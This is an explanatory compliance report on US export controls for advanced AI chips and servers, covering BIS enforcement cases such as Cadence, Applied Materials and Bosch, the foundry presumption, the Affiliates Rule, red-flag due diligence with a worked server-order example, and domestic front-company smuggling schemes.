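In BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the strongest evidence of knowledge comes from the subsidiary's sales staff. Three months after the university's listing, one of them emailed colleagues to be careful about what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive". The subsidiary invited CSCC's people to training abroad in letters that were addressed to them at the university and promised to pay their expenses. An expense report for meals with CSCC twice named the university as the customer. Technicians saw Cadence's equipment on the university's campus, which one of them described as "military based". The address in the customer database also pointed to the university, because the street did not exist and its name was nearly the same as that of a real street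 on the campus.

Managers and finance staff had weaker clues. A vice president for the Asia Pacific region wrote in 2016 that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe machines, and later approved two of the sales. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about [CSCC] in English". A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either, and two credit databases did not list the company. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead, and the subsidiary exported another $15.6 million to the company.

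In September 2020, after tightening their checks in response to a rule change, Cadence's American lawyers found the link and stopped the sales. But Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts, along with software and chip designs it had already delivered, to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. CSCC and Phytium shared staff, and one Cadence employee called them "the same customer". BIS charged Cadence for the transfer under General Prohibition Ten. Although Cadence had stopped selling to CSCC, the rule still barred it from dealing with the items CSCC already had, because it had reason to know they had been exported illegally.

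The remaining three charges did not involve knowledge. Gaps in Cadence's systems allowed Huawei and two other listed chip companies to download its software after Cadence had closed their accounts. Cadence withheld the license keys for most of the downloads, but BIS still charged them as unlicensed exports.

### Was Cadence the first "high probability" case?

In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025), Michael Huneke called Cadence the first significant corporate case driven by the full definition of knowledge rather than by the company's actual knowledge. He and Carlson had predicted that BIS would use the phrase "high probability" more often. The article also mentions a "precursor" settlement of August 15, 2024, the date of the TE settlement.

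The wording of the Cadence order supports Huneke. BIS quoted the full definition of knowledge, and in 58 of the 61 charges it alleged "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability". The TE charges contain almost the same phrase.

Cadence's sales office knew who the customer was from the beginning, as shown by a salesperson's warning to colleagues about using the university's name. BIS said in its announcement that Cadence had admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary "knowingly transferred" sensitive technology. In the parallel criminal case, Cadence agreed to plead guilty, and the Department of Justice described exports that the company and its employees made "despite having knowledge" that CSCC was an alias. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, Cadence had one export control officer at the time,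 and some employees earned commissions on their sales. That may explain why the knowledge took five years to reach headquarters.

The lower standard would have mattered if BIS had only had the evidence from the finance staff, who had no proof that CSCC was the university. But BIS did not allege that the finance staff were aware of a high probability that it was, only that they knew things that "should have prompted further due diligence". So Cadence was the first large settlement in which BIS relied on the phrase "high probability", but BIS could have proved most of the case without it.

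Other companies should be more worried by BIS's allegation in the order that the subsidiary exported with reason to know who CSCC was, "or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". The quoted wording is not in the EAR definition of knowledge. It resembles the "reasonable person" test that BIS proposed in 2004 and withdrew two years later. The individual charges use only the official wording, and Cadence settled, so nobody has tested whether a failure to investigate further would be enough on its own to establish knowledge.

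### Companies that misread the rules

Applied Materials knew its customer was SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. It had long sold SMIC its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change the silicon's electrical properties. On September 25, 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items, including these machines. The company's trade compliance group told senior executives the same day. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

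Applied Materials requested licenses, but it also sped up a plan it had started in the spring. Its factory in Massachusetts would partly build each machine, then send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish assembling the machine, test it and ship it to SMIC. The day after BIS's letter, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while BIS considered the applications, and expected that losing SMIC entirely would cost it more than $1 billion a year.

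Applied Materials' legal theory was that its work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines, making them foreign products outside the EAR. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine passed a checklist based on this theory. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that does not appear in the EAR. In its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, BIS concluded that the machines were still American and needed a license to go from Korea to China.

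The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". That goes further than the order, in which BIS accepted that the company had acted on a "misunderstanding" and did not charge it with knowledge. But BIS described the commercial pressure at length and noted that the company built this process for SMIC alone. The company was plainly trying to keep selling to SMIC without waiting for a license. The order does not settle how hard the company tried to find out whether its theory was right.

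The Bosch case involved a different misreading. Two of the German company's subsidiaries supplied Huawei with motion sensors and car software made outside the United States. From August 2020, the foreign direct product rule required a license for such items if essential production equipment was based on American technology and the seller had "knowledge" that Huawei was a party to the sale. Bosch knew Huawei was a party because Huawei was its customer, but it misunderstood the equipment condition. A compliance employee in Germany advised that the sensors were exempt if they contained less than 25% US content, which is the test under a separate rule.

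In BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), BIS listed the occasions on which somebody could have corrected the advice:

- In September 2020 a contractor that assembled and tested the sensors warned that sending them to Huawei might be illegal. Bosch's purchasing staff took no further action.
- The same month, compliance staff in the United States asked for details of the production equipment. An executive, busy with the global chip shortage, hoped that "the quest for information is not needed".
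- In 2021 an equipment supplier asked for a certificate that its machines would not be used for Huawei's products. A compliance employee gave the correct advice, but the executive passed on the old email and the factory signed.
- In 2023 another supplier cited the rule and a $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei. A compliance employee attributed the warning to the supplier's "internal policy".

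Between 2021 and 2024, Bosch employees signed certificates promising not to supply a category of listed companies that included Huawei. They later explained that they had not realized Huawei was in it. Bosch has more than 400,000 employees, but for most of this period its US team had one person working mainly on American export controls and a second helping part-time.

These warnings came from outside companies and from Bosch's own staff. A seller that ignored similar warnings about a customer could expect BIS to allege conscious disregard. BIS charged Bosch only with strict liability, possibly because the warnings concerned the law rather than the customer, or because Bosch had reported itself.

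Smaller companies have made simpler mistakes. Kharon (2026), a research firm, describes several other cases over sales to SMIC, each of which ended in a penalty of about $1.5 million or more. Coastal PVA Technology, which sells chipmaking brushes, had no written export policy and told BIS that it was unaware of the ban. The Chinese subsidiary of the German company Exyte hadn't realized that a sale between two companies inside China could need an American license, a mistake that someone reselling servers in Malaysia could easily make too.

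### What self-disclosure is worth

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS, which calls this a voluntary self-disclosure. Under the approach BIS proposed in 2015, the starting point for a penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers it "egregious". BIS revised the details in September 2024. The starting figure is now up to the value of the goods if the case is not egregious, and up to the legal maximum if it is. If the company disclosed the violation, each limit is halved.

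Bosch's penalty was exactly half the value of its shipments, which fits a non-egregious case that the company had disclosed. Applied Materials' penalty was exactly twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum, which points to an egregious case without disclosure, even though BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. BIS did not name the category in either order. At Bosch's rate, Applied Materials would have paid about $63 million, a quarter of its actual penalty.

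Fisher-Owens, a lawyer Kharon interviewed, took the Applied Materials penalty as a sign that BIS will seek large penalties where there is "no real mitigation". Fisher-Owens also thought BIS believes that large companies ignore small penalties.

Disclosure doesn't always bring the penalty below the value of the goods. TE also reported its violations, yet it paid more than three times the value of the goods it had sold. Its shipments averaged only about $22,000, so the legal maximum was based on the fixed amount per violation, then about $365,000. For 79 violations, the maximum was roughly $29 million, and TE paid a fifth of that. By contrast, GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, sent $17.1 million in silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company and paid a reduced penalty of $500,000, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson.

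Disclosure can also affect a criminal case. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute Bosch, citing its disclosure, its cooperation, the 66 employees it had added to its compliance staff, and the BIS penalty. Bosch had to give up the $11.4 million in pre-tax profit it made from the sales, but the two agencies credited each other's payments, so it paid about $36.2 million in total. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) calls this the first such decision by the department's National Security Division under its new policy for companies.

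In its letter, the department noted Bosch's belief that nobody acted willfully, but did not itself find that the company's mistakes were innocent. Prosecutors decided not to investigate further, though they can reopen the matter if new information changes their assessment. The letter does not protect any individual from prosecution.

### When BIS announces the probability

In the Cadence and TE cases, BIS found its evidence of knowledge in the companies' own emails and documents. BIS can also give companies knowledge by notifying them. In September 2020, it sent Applied Materials a letter about one customer. In May 2025, it issued guidance on Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, that gave notice to everyone who buys, finances or uses them.

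Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025), Huneke's law firm, calls this the first guidance on applying General Prohibition Ten to Chinese chips. The guidance is based on BIS's view that there is "a high probability that a BIS license was required" during the chips' design and production.

General Prohibition Ten applies only if a violation has occurred, so it would not cover a chip whose maker had the required license. BIS did not state the probability that a license was missing and left the user to find out. This may matter little in practice, since BIS would be unlikely to license Huawei to make advanced AI chips and knows which licenses it has granted. But a company accused of using Ascend chips could argue that the guidance warned it about a license requirement, not a violation.

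The announcements on BIS's news page up to mid-November 2026 include no penalty for using one of these chips, so the argument remains untested. The guidance may still have deterred companies, since those with American suppliers have a lot to lose by being the first test case. BIS also warned in May 2025 that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training AI models that might support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule.

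### Chips that foundries must presume are controlled

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, the month after BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule, which it later applied to Bosch. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched that silicon. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but BIS had announced none by mid-November 2026.

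The case showed a weakness in relying on what a foundry knows. BIS (2025) explained in the preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer can also order plain dies, the bare pieces of silicon, and have another company combine them into a more powerful product. BIS had already told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

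BIS therefore replaced the question of what the foundry knew with a presumption, which works as follows:

1. The foundry looks at its own manufacturing process. The presumption covers logic chips made with roughly 16-nanometer technology or anything more advanced. No customer can mislead the foundry about this.
2. If the process is covered, the foundry must presume that the chip is in the strictest category of 3A090 and that it is meant for data centers, whatever the customer says.
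3. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS's first list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A designer that BIS hasn't approved may still count as "authorized" if it has its headquarters in an eligible country, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
4. Without a suitable designer, the foundry can rely on the packaging, the stage at which the die goes into its finished casing. The foundry must package the chip itself, outside China and the other Country Group D:5 countries, or leave it to one of the packaging companies that BIS has approved. Whoever packages it must confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
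5. If neither route works, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled and get a license wherever such a chip needs one.

The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of the silicon. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter die has about 20 billion, which is below the limit, but two of them in one package have about 40 billion, which is above it. This is why the rule requires a trusted packager to count the transistors in the finished product. A foundry that sends bare dies to an unapproved packager can't use this route, however small the dies are.

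A Chinese designer such as Sophgo cannot become approved or authorized, so today TSMC would have to package Sophgo's chips itself or send them to an approved packager. TSMC is one of the 24 companies on the approved packaging list, so BIS still relies on TSMC's own account of the finished chip.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on their authorized designers, using a form that covers ownership, screening and warning signs. Any worrying answer counts as a red flag until the foundry resolves it. BIS always meant authorized status to be temporary for designers that had not sought approval. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to December 31, 2026, after which applicants may keep the status for 180 days. Since November 2026, designers in Israel and the other countries that lost the authorized route have needed BIS's approval, the packaging route or a license.

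The presumption makes BIS's cases easier to prove. To prove that a foundry had knowledge, BIS has to show that its staff were aware of a high probability that the chips were for Huawei. Under the presumption, a foundry that ships with no license, no eligible designer and no transistor count has exported a controlled chip. If the destination needs a license, that is a strict-liability violation, which BIS can establish without having to prove knowledge. The presumption also burdens honest designers. A startup making a large networking chip must prove that its product is not an AI chip or seek BIS's approval, while a company on the list has to do neither.

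According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the foundry rule's presumption does not extend to computers in entry 4A090, which covers servers that contain the chips. A distributor selling these servers still has to judge the buyer from the facts of the order.

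## Checking an order before the sale: warning signs and how to resolve them

BIS doesn't prescribe one procedure for checking an order for AI servers, but its rules and guidance suggest this sequence:

1. Classify the item, to find out whether the EAR control it as an advanced AI chip.
2. Screen all the parties against the government's lists.
3. Trace the ownership of the buyer and the end user to their ultimate parents.
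4. Establish what the end user will do with the servers, and at which site.
5. Look for red flags.
6. Resolve each red flag with evidence.
7. Decide whether to ship.
8. Record what the company found and the reasons for its decision.

If the buyer has described the order truthfully, the first four steps show whether it needs a license. Red flags matter because the buyer may have lied.

### When a seller has to investigate

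BIS's general advice on red flags is in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, the "Know Your Customer" guidance. A seller that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer tells it, and has no duty to verify those statements unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it.

When a seller receives information that raises a red flag, it has a duty to inquire about the end use, the end user and the final destination. It must then reexamine all the information and judge whether the red flag has an innocent explanation. For example, a customer with a minimal website may be a new subsidiary of a well-known company, which the seller can confirm by calling the parent on a number it found independently. A seller that finds no such explanation and ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the diversion.

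These rules might tempt a company to learn as little as possible, so BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. A company may also be self-blinding if it has no procedure for passing what its employees know to senior officials who can evaluate it.

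Following the guidance is not a complete defense. BIS says the guidance does not "change or interpret" the EAR, and a seller can commit a strict-liability violation without seeing any red flags. The exception for express requirements now also covers the records of customer checks that sellers are expected to get from data centers under the November 2026 rule. Under the rule's text, as quoted in National Law Review, a data center's refusal is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before shipping. This partly settles the lawyers' disagreement over such refusals.

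### Classifying the server and screening the names

Classification starts with the chip's TPP and performance density, but the code on the finished server can be misleading. Some AI servers have the code 5A992.z, which is in a part of the control list that deals with encryption. The ".z" marks an item that contains an advanced AI chip but is classified under another entry. A seller that searched its catalog only for 3A090 and 4A090 would miss these servers.

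The government's Consolidated Screening List combines the Entity List with other lists from the Commerce, Treasury and State departments. A seller should check the end user, the freight forwarder and any other intermediary as well as the buyer. A name search can still fail. In the TE Connectivity case, a distributor's spelling matched nothing on the list, and in the Cadence case, the customer used a name that BIS had not yet listed.

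Searching for addresses and people can catch some of these cases. The Know Your Customer guidance treats it as a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List. It is also a red flag if a new customer requests a product that the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the list. Either may mean that a listed company is operating under a new name.

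### Tracing the owners, and the 50 percent rule

A seller of advanced AI chips has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent, because a sale to a buyer with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever the buyer is. A separate rule, which BIS has suspended, would make the seller add up the stakes of all the buyer's owners that are on restricted-party lists.

Until September 2025, the Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS listed that one too. BIS said in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025) that it was spending considerable effort listing such subsidiaries one by one.

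The new rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules so companies could use checks they already had.

The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 20%, so the rule covers the buyer. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer, even though the listed company's share of it is only 25%. If the listed company owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the buyer, the rule does not cover the buyer.

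The rule does not cover US companies, or companies that a listed party controls without owning half. But BIS said that a large minority stake or shared board members are a red flag. It also gave sellers an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the parties, with strict liability for mistakes. This duty exists before any red flag appears, which reverses the usual position under the Know Your Customer guidance. A seller that knows of a listed owner but can't find out the size of the stake must resolve the doubt, apply for a license, or find an exception that allows the sale.

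The rule applied for only six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own new controls on rare earth minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027, matching the latest extension of the truce. According to National Law Review, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool, and BIS could suspend, revise or restore it at short notice.

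The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods. A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still needs a license for advanced AI chips because its ultimate parent is in China. The Affiliates Rule would matter where listed companies together own half of a buyer but none of them is its parent, or where the listed owner is from a country outside Country Group D:5. A seller taking orders now for delivery after January 10 should ask about such stakes.

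### What BIS tells sellers of AI chips to look for

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on May 13, 2025, lists 11 red flags and seven due diligence actions specifically for this trade. The table groups them by the question they help to answer. One red flag combines an unknown installation address with an unknown parent company, so it appears in two rows.

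| Question | Red flags | Due diligence actions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the customer have a business that needs these chips? | It received no advanced AI chips before October 2022. It received some before then but far more afterwards. It has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. The final recipient on the paperwork is a business that wouldn't need many AI chips, such as a bank, a mail center or a freight forwarder. | Check when the company was incorporated, and whether this was after October 2022. Check that the order fits the end user's line of business and the intended use. |
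| Who owns it? | The seller can't determine where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer won't say. The customer shares an address with a party on a government list, or has a similar one. | Check the ownership structure for a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. |
| Where will the chips go? | The seller doesn't know the delivery or installation address. The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person would use. The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. The purchaser's address is in a country that needs a license. | Tell the customer before doing business that the EAR control the chips, and which countries would need a license. |
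| Can the site run them, and for whom? | The data center doesn't or can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space. A customer that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China. | Get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. Look harder at data centers that can power 10 megawatts or more of AI servers. |
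| What will the customer promise? | Refusing to make a requested statement may also be a red flag, though it is not one of the 11. | Get an end-user certificate that names all the parties and rules out military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. |

BIS recommends the due diligence actions for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power, especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists mainly of US allies. A seller should therefore take these steps with such customers before any red flag appears.

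The red flags differ greatly in strength. The dates in the first row refer to the original controls of October 2022, because a company that began buying afterwards may be buying for a Chinese company that no longer can. But many honest AI companies have started up since then, so a seller that rejected every customer without an earlier purchase history would turn away much of the industry. A data center without enough electricity is a stronger sign because it is hard to explain innocently.

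The older list in the Know Your Customer guidance had 29 red flags in January 2026. Many concern the buyer's behavior, which salespeople are best placed to notice. The customer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, know little about the product's performance, or offer cash where a buyer would normally want financing. It may decline installation, training or maintenance, be vague about delivery dates, or name a freight forwarder as the final destination. A distributor's order that doesn't identify an end user is also a red flag, particularly for advanced computing products, because the supplier would normally know who will use them.

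### What a signed certificate proves

In an end-user certificate, the customer names the end user, describes the intended use and promises to follow the rules. BIS suggests that the form record each party's role and contact details, the addresses for delivery and installation, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents. The customer should also state whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power. A customer that provides cloud services should confirm that it isn't giving companies from China or the other D:5 countries access for training AI models.

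A seller that has seen no red flags can rely on the certificate. If there are red flags, the signature adds little, because someone who plans to divert the servers will sign too. In the TE case, distributors put other companies' names on the certificates. An honest signer can also be mistaken, as Bosch's employees were about Huawei.

The certificate is more useful as a list of claims to check than as proof. BIS tells exporters to look for mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the supposed customer. The seller can look up the owner in a company register and ask the data center about its tenant, using contact details that didn't come from the buyer. BIS also recommends that suppliers confirm the data center's statements by visiting it or using independent certified auditors. Unlike another form signed by the buyer, these checks can turn up evidence that contradicts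 the buyer's claims.

### An order for 64 servers

Suppose a US company receives an order for 64 servers from a new customer, a reseller in Taiwan. Each server contains eight Nvidia H200 chips, 512 in all. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, the order is worth $19.2 million, and the maximum civil penalty for exporting it illegally would be twice that, $38.4 million, for each violation.

The server is a controlled item, but Taiwan is not among the destinations that require a license. If the reseller were in Malaysia, the seller could ship without a license only to a recipient with a US headquarters or ultimate parent. According to National Law Review, the seller would then have to report the parties, destination, product and quantity to BIS by the first business day of the next month.

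None of the names appears on the Consolidated Screening List. The reseller has local owners and says that the end user is a Taiwanese software company founded in 2024. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the software company, and the reseller says it doesn't know who owns the holding company. The reseller wants no installation or support, and the site address it gives is on an industrial estate.

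The seller can check whether the site has enough power for the order. If each server draws 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, the 64 servers would need 832 kilowatts. If the site's operator says it can supply only 200 kilowatts, that is enough for 15 servers, and the other 49 would have to sit idle or go somewhere else.

The order is much too big for the site, but it is small by BIS's standards. On the same assumptions, a 10-megawatt data center could run about 770 of these servers, so the order would use about 8% of that data center's power. BIS's advice to look harder at large data centers wouldn't apply to this site. BIS gives that advice for a different reason, which is that a large data center may well be able to run the servers but could also provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

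The data center control of November 2026 applies to much smaller sites. The 64 servers have a total TPP of about 8.1 million, below the control's threshold of 12 million. According to National Law Review, it takes 95 such servers to pass the threshold, and on the assumptions above they would need only about 1.2 megawatts. A seller that asked about a data center's customers only at sites of 10 megawatts or more would therefore miss many sites that the control covers.

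If the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, the 64 servers would total 18.4 million and could pass the threshold by themselves. The threshold also counts computing power from linked sites, so the seller needs to know what else the operator provides to Chinese and other D:5 companies. On BIS's reading of the older rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, the sale would need a license even below the threshold if a Chinese company were to use more than half of the data center's computing power.

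### How warning signs add up

The order now has four red flags: a young company, an unknown parent, a refusal of installation and support, and a site without enough power. The earlier example treated all warning signs as equally strong, but the table gives each red flag its own rates. These are again invented, because no one publishes real ones. The table starts with 100,000 orders from new resellers, of which 2,000 (2%) will end in diversion. At each step it adds a red flag and counts the orders that have every red flag up to that point.

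| Red flag | Share of diverted orders that have it | Share of honest orders that have it | Diverted orders left | Honest orders left | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| End user founded after October 2022 | 70% | 35% | 1,400 | 34,300 | 4% |
| Ultimate parent unknown | 60% | 15% | 840 | 5,145 | 14% |
| No installation or support wanted | 50% | 10% | 420 | 515 | 45% |
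| Site lacks power for the order | 40% | 2% | 168 | 10 | 94% |

The effect of a red flag depends on how much more common it is in diverted orders than in honest ones. The end user's age barely matters, because many honest customers are also young. The power shortage is twenty times as common in diverted orders, but the chance of diversion would be 29% if it were the only red flag. It raises the chance to 94% only because the other red flags have already ruled out most of the honest orders.

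A company can easily miss warning signs if it divides up the work. The sales department may accept that the end user is a startup, the support desk that the buyer has its own technicians, and the shipping department that the site will get more power. Each explanation may be reasonable by itself, but no one has considered them together. The guidance therefore requires the company to reevaluate all the information after its inquiry, and someone senior needs to see it for the same reason.

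The calculation also assumes that the red flags are independent, but they may not be. For instance, young companies often have complicated ownership. If 30% of honest young companies had an unknown parent, instead of 15%, the final figure would be 89%. Counting several signs of the same fact as separate evidence can make an honest startup look much worse than it is.

If 99% of honest buyers and 95% of dishonest ones would sign a certificate, getting a signed one would lower the chance of diversion from 94.2% to 94.0%.

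Checking the site would help far more. The reseller might explain that it tests equipment at the industrial estate and that the servers will go to a commercial data center nearby. If so, the power shortage no longer counts as a warning sign, and the chance of diversion returns to 45%. An independent auditor might then visit the data center and confirm that the end user has a contract for 900 kilowatts. If an audit would confirm this for 90% of honest orders and 9% of diverted ones, the chance of diversion falls to about 7.5%.

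A 7.5% probability is not "high" under any reading of the standard, but the seller doesn't know who owns the end user. If the ultimate parent is in China, the sale needs a license even if the servers never leave Taiwan. The audit didn't cover ownership, so the seller still has reason to ask about it despite the low overall figure.

### Deciding what to do

The seller can ship the order, ask for more information, apply for a license, refuse the sale or report it. Whichever it chooses, it should record each red flag, the questions it asked, the evidence it received, and who made the decision. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years. An unanswered warning in the file can help BIS prove knowledge, as the credit manager's email about CSCC might have done in the Cadence case. But without a file, the company couldn't show that it had resolved the doubt.

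Shipping is reasonable if no license requirement applies and the seller has explained every red flag, preferably with evidence from someone other than the buyer. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller shipping without a license must also tell the recipient that the recipient will need BIS's permission if it later starts supplying restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese or other D:5 companies.

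Asking more questions makes sense when the seller can check the answers. Here the seller should ask who owns the holding company and request documents that prove it. Open questions work better than leading ones. The seller can verify the answer to "Who will use the servers, and who is your contact at the data center?", but a dishonest buyer will know what to say when asked "These aren't going to China, are they?" If every answer raises a new doubt, the seller has probably asked enough.

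If the seller still has concerns but wants to make the sale, it can submit everything it knows to BIS in a license application and wait. This suits a buyer who is willing to be open but can't prove everything and doesn't need the servers soon. An honest buyer in China would have reason to order directly from the United States rather than through Taiwan, because the case-by-case review that BIS adopted for H200s in January 2026 does not cover reexports from Taiwan.

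Refusing is best when the buyer won't answer questions or when the evidence contradicts its statements. The seller doesn't need to prove diversion to refuse. In this example, if the reseller won't identify the end user's parent and won't wait for a license, the seller should refuse, even after the successful audit. The seller would lose the profit on $19.2 million of servers, or less if another customer wants them, but would avoid the risk of a much larger penalty.

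A buyer who is refused can try another supplier, who may see fewer of the red flags. The EAR do not generally require a company to report an order it has turned down, but the Know Your Customer guidance gives a telephone number for the Office of Export Enforcement. A report is most useful when the seller has specific evidence, such as a false address or forged document, that investigators could match with orders elsewhere. If some of the servers have already shipped, the seller should also stop further deliveries and service, and consider a voluntary self-disclosure.

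## Checking a buyer inside the United States

The seller in the example had to work out whether the sale needed a license because the reseller was in Taiwan. A sale between two companies inside the United States normally needs no license, however powerful the chips are, because it is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

### Why a front company wants a US address

Prosecutors have described several schemes in which an American company with no use of its own for AI chips bought them from an American supplier, in a sale that looked lawful, and then exported them illegally.

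A supplier has fewer occasions to check anything in a domestic sale. It doesn't have to compare the chip's classification with a destination or file the electronic declaration that the government requires for valuable exports. The front company files that declaration, so the first official record of where the chips are going comes from the party with the most reason to lie. Many of BIS's red flags are also less useful, because they concern foreign addresses and foreign parent companies. A supplier that traced the ownership of Janford Realtor, the company in the first case below, would have found two people living in the United States.

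In the Texas investigation known as Operation Gatekeeper, a front company told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for an American end user, according to The Wire China. American fronts may now be even more useful to smugglers, because the November 2026 rule exempts buyers with US headquarters from its new license requirement.

### When the first seller is liable

A supplier that honestly expects its customer to use the chips in the United States has usually broken no rule, even if the chips end up in Shenzhen. That changes if the supplier knows more about where the chips are going.

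General Prohibition Ten covers domestic sales as well as exports. A supplier in Alabama can therefore violate it by selling chips to a company in Florida while aware of a high probability that the buyer will export them without a license. The violation is a crime if the supplier commits it willfully.

Section 764.2(b) of the EAR separately prohibits causing or aiding someone else's violation, and its text doesn't mention knowledge. FedEx argued in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022) that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge, but on the narrow ground that Commerce had not plainly exceeded its powers. A supplier that delivered chips to an office in Tampa has a better argument than FedEx that it did not aid an export, because FedEx itself carries goods out of the country.

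Conspiracy requires an agreement. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that dealers who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join a conspiracy merely by knowing how the distillers would use the supplies. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product, so the quantities suggested that the wholesaler was knowingly taking part in a conspiracy.

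Under conspiracy law, AI chips fall somewhere between the sugar in United States v. Falcone, where the suppliers were not held to be conspirators, and the morphine in Direct Sales Co. v. United States, where the supplier was. Any American company may buy as many chips as it likes, but few have a use for hundreds of them, and everyone in the trade knows about the export controls. Prosecutors don't have to prove conspiracy to convict a supplier, though, because General Prohibition Ten lets them charge it for selling chips it knows will be illegally exported.

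Some sales that look domestic are actually exports. If a foreign company buys servers and sends its own freight forwarder to collect them in Los Angeles, section 758.3 of the EAR normally makes the American seller the exporter. The seller then has to get any license the shipment needs, unless the foreign buyer has taken on that responsibility in writing.

### Janford Realtor

On November 19, 2025, a federal court in Florida unsealed an indictment charging four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the four used Janford Realtor, LLC, a Tampa company that two of them owned, as a front to buy the chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the company never took part in a real estate transaction.

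The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 5,000, just above the main threshold. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The government is asking the court to confiscate the H200s.

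Prosecutors say the conspirators received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. A Justice Department official accused them of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities". None of them applied for a license, although prosecutors allege they knew they needed one.

Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, is the supplier among the defendants. The indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025). Raymond was about to become chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company, but Corvex withdrew the offer and said it had no part in the alleged conduct. Janford paid Raymond's distributor about $2 million, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025).

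| Defendant | Part that prosecutors allege | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, Tampa | Co-owned Janford, found customers in China, bought the chips | 18, including nine of money laundering |
| Brian Raymond, Huntsville | Supplied chips for illegal export | 12, including seven of money laundering |
| Cham "Tony" Li, San Leandro, California | Co-owned Janford, found customers in China | 4 |
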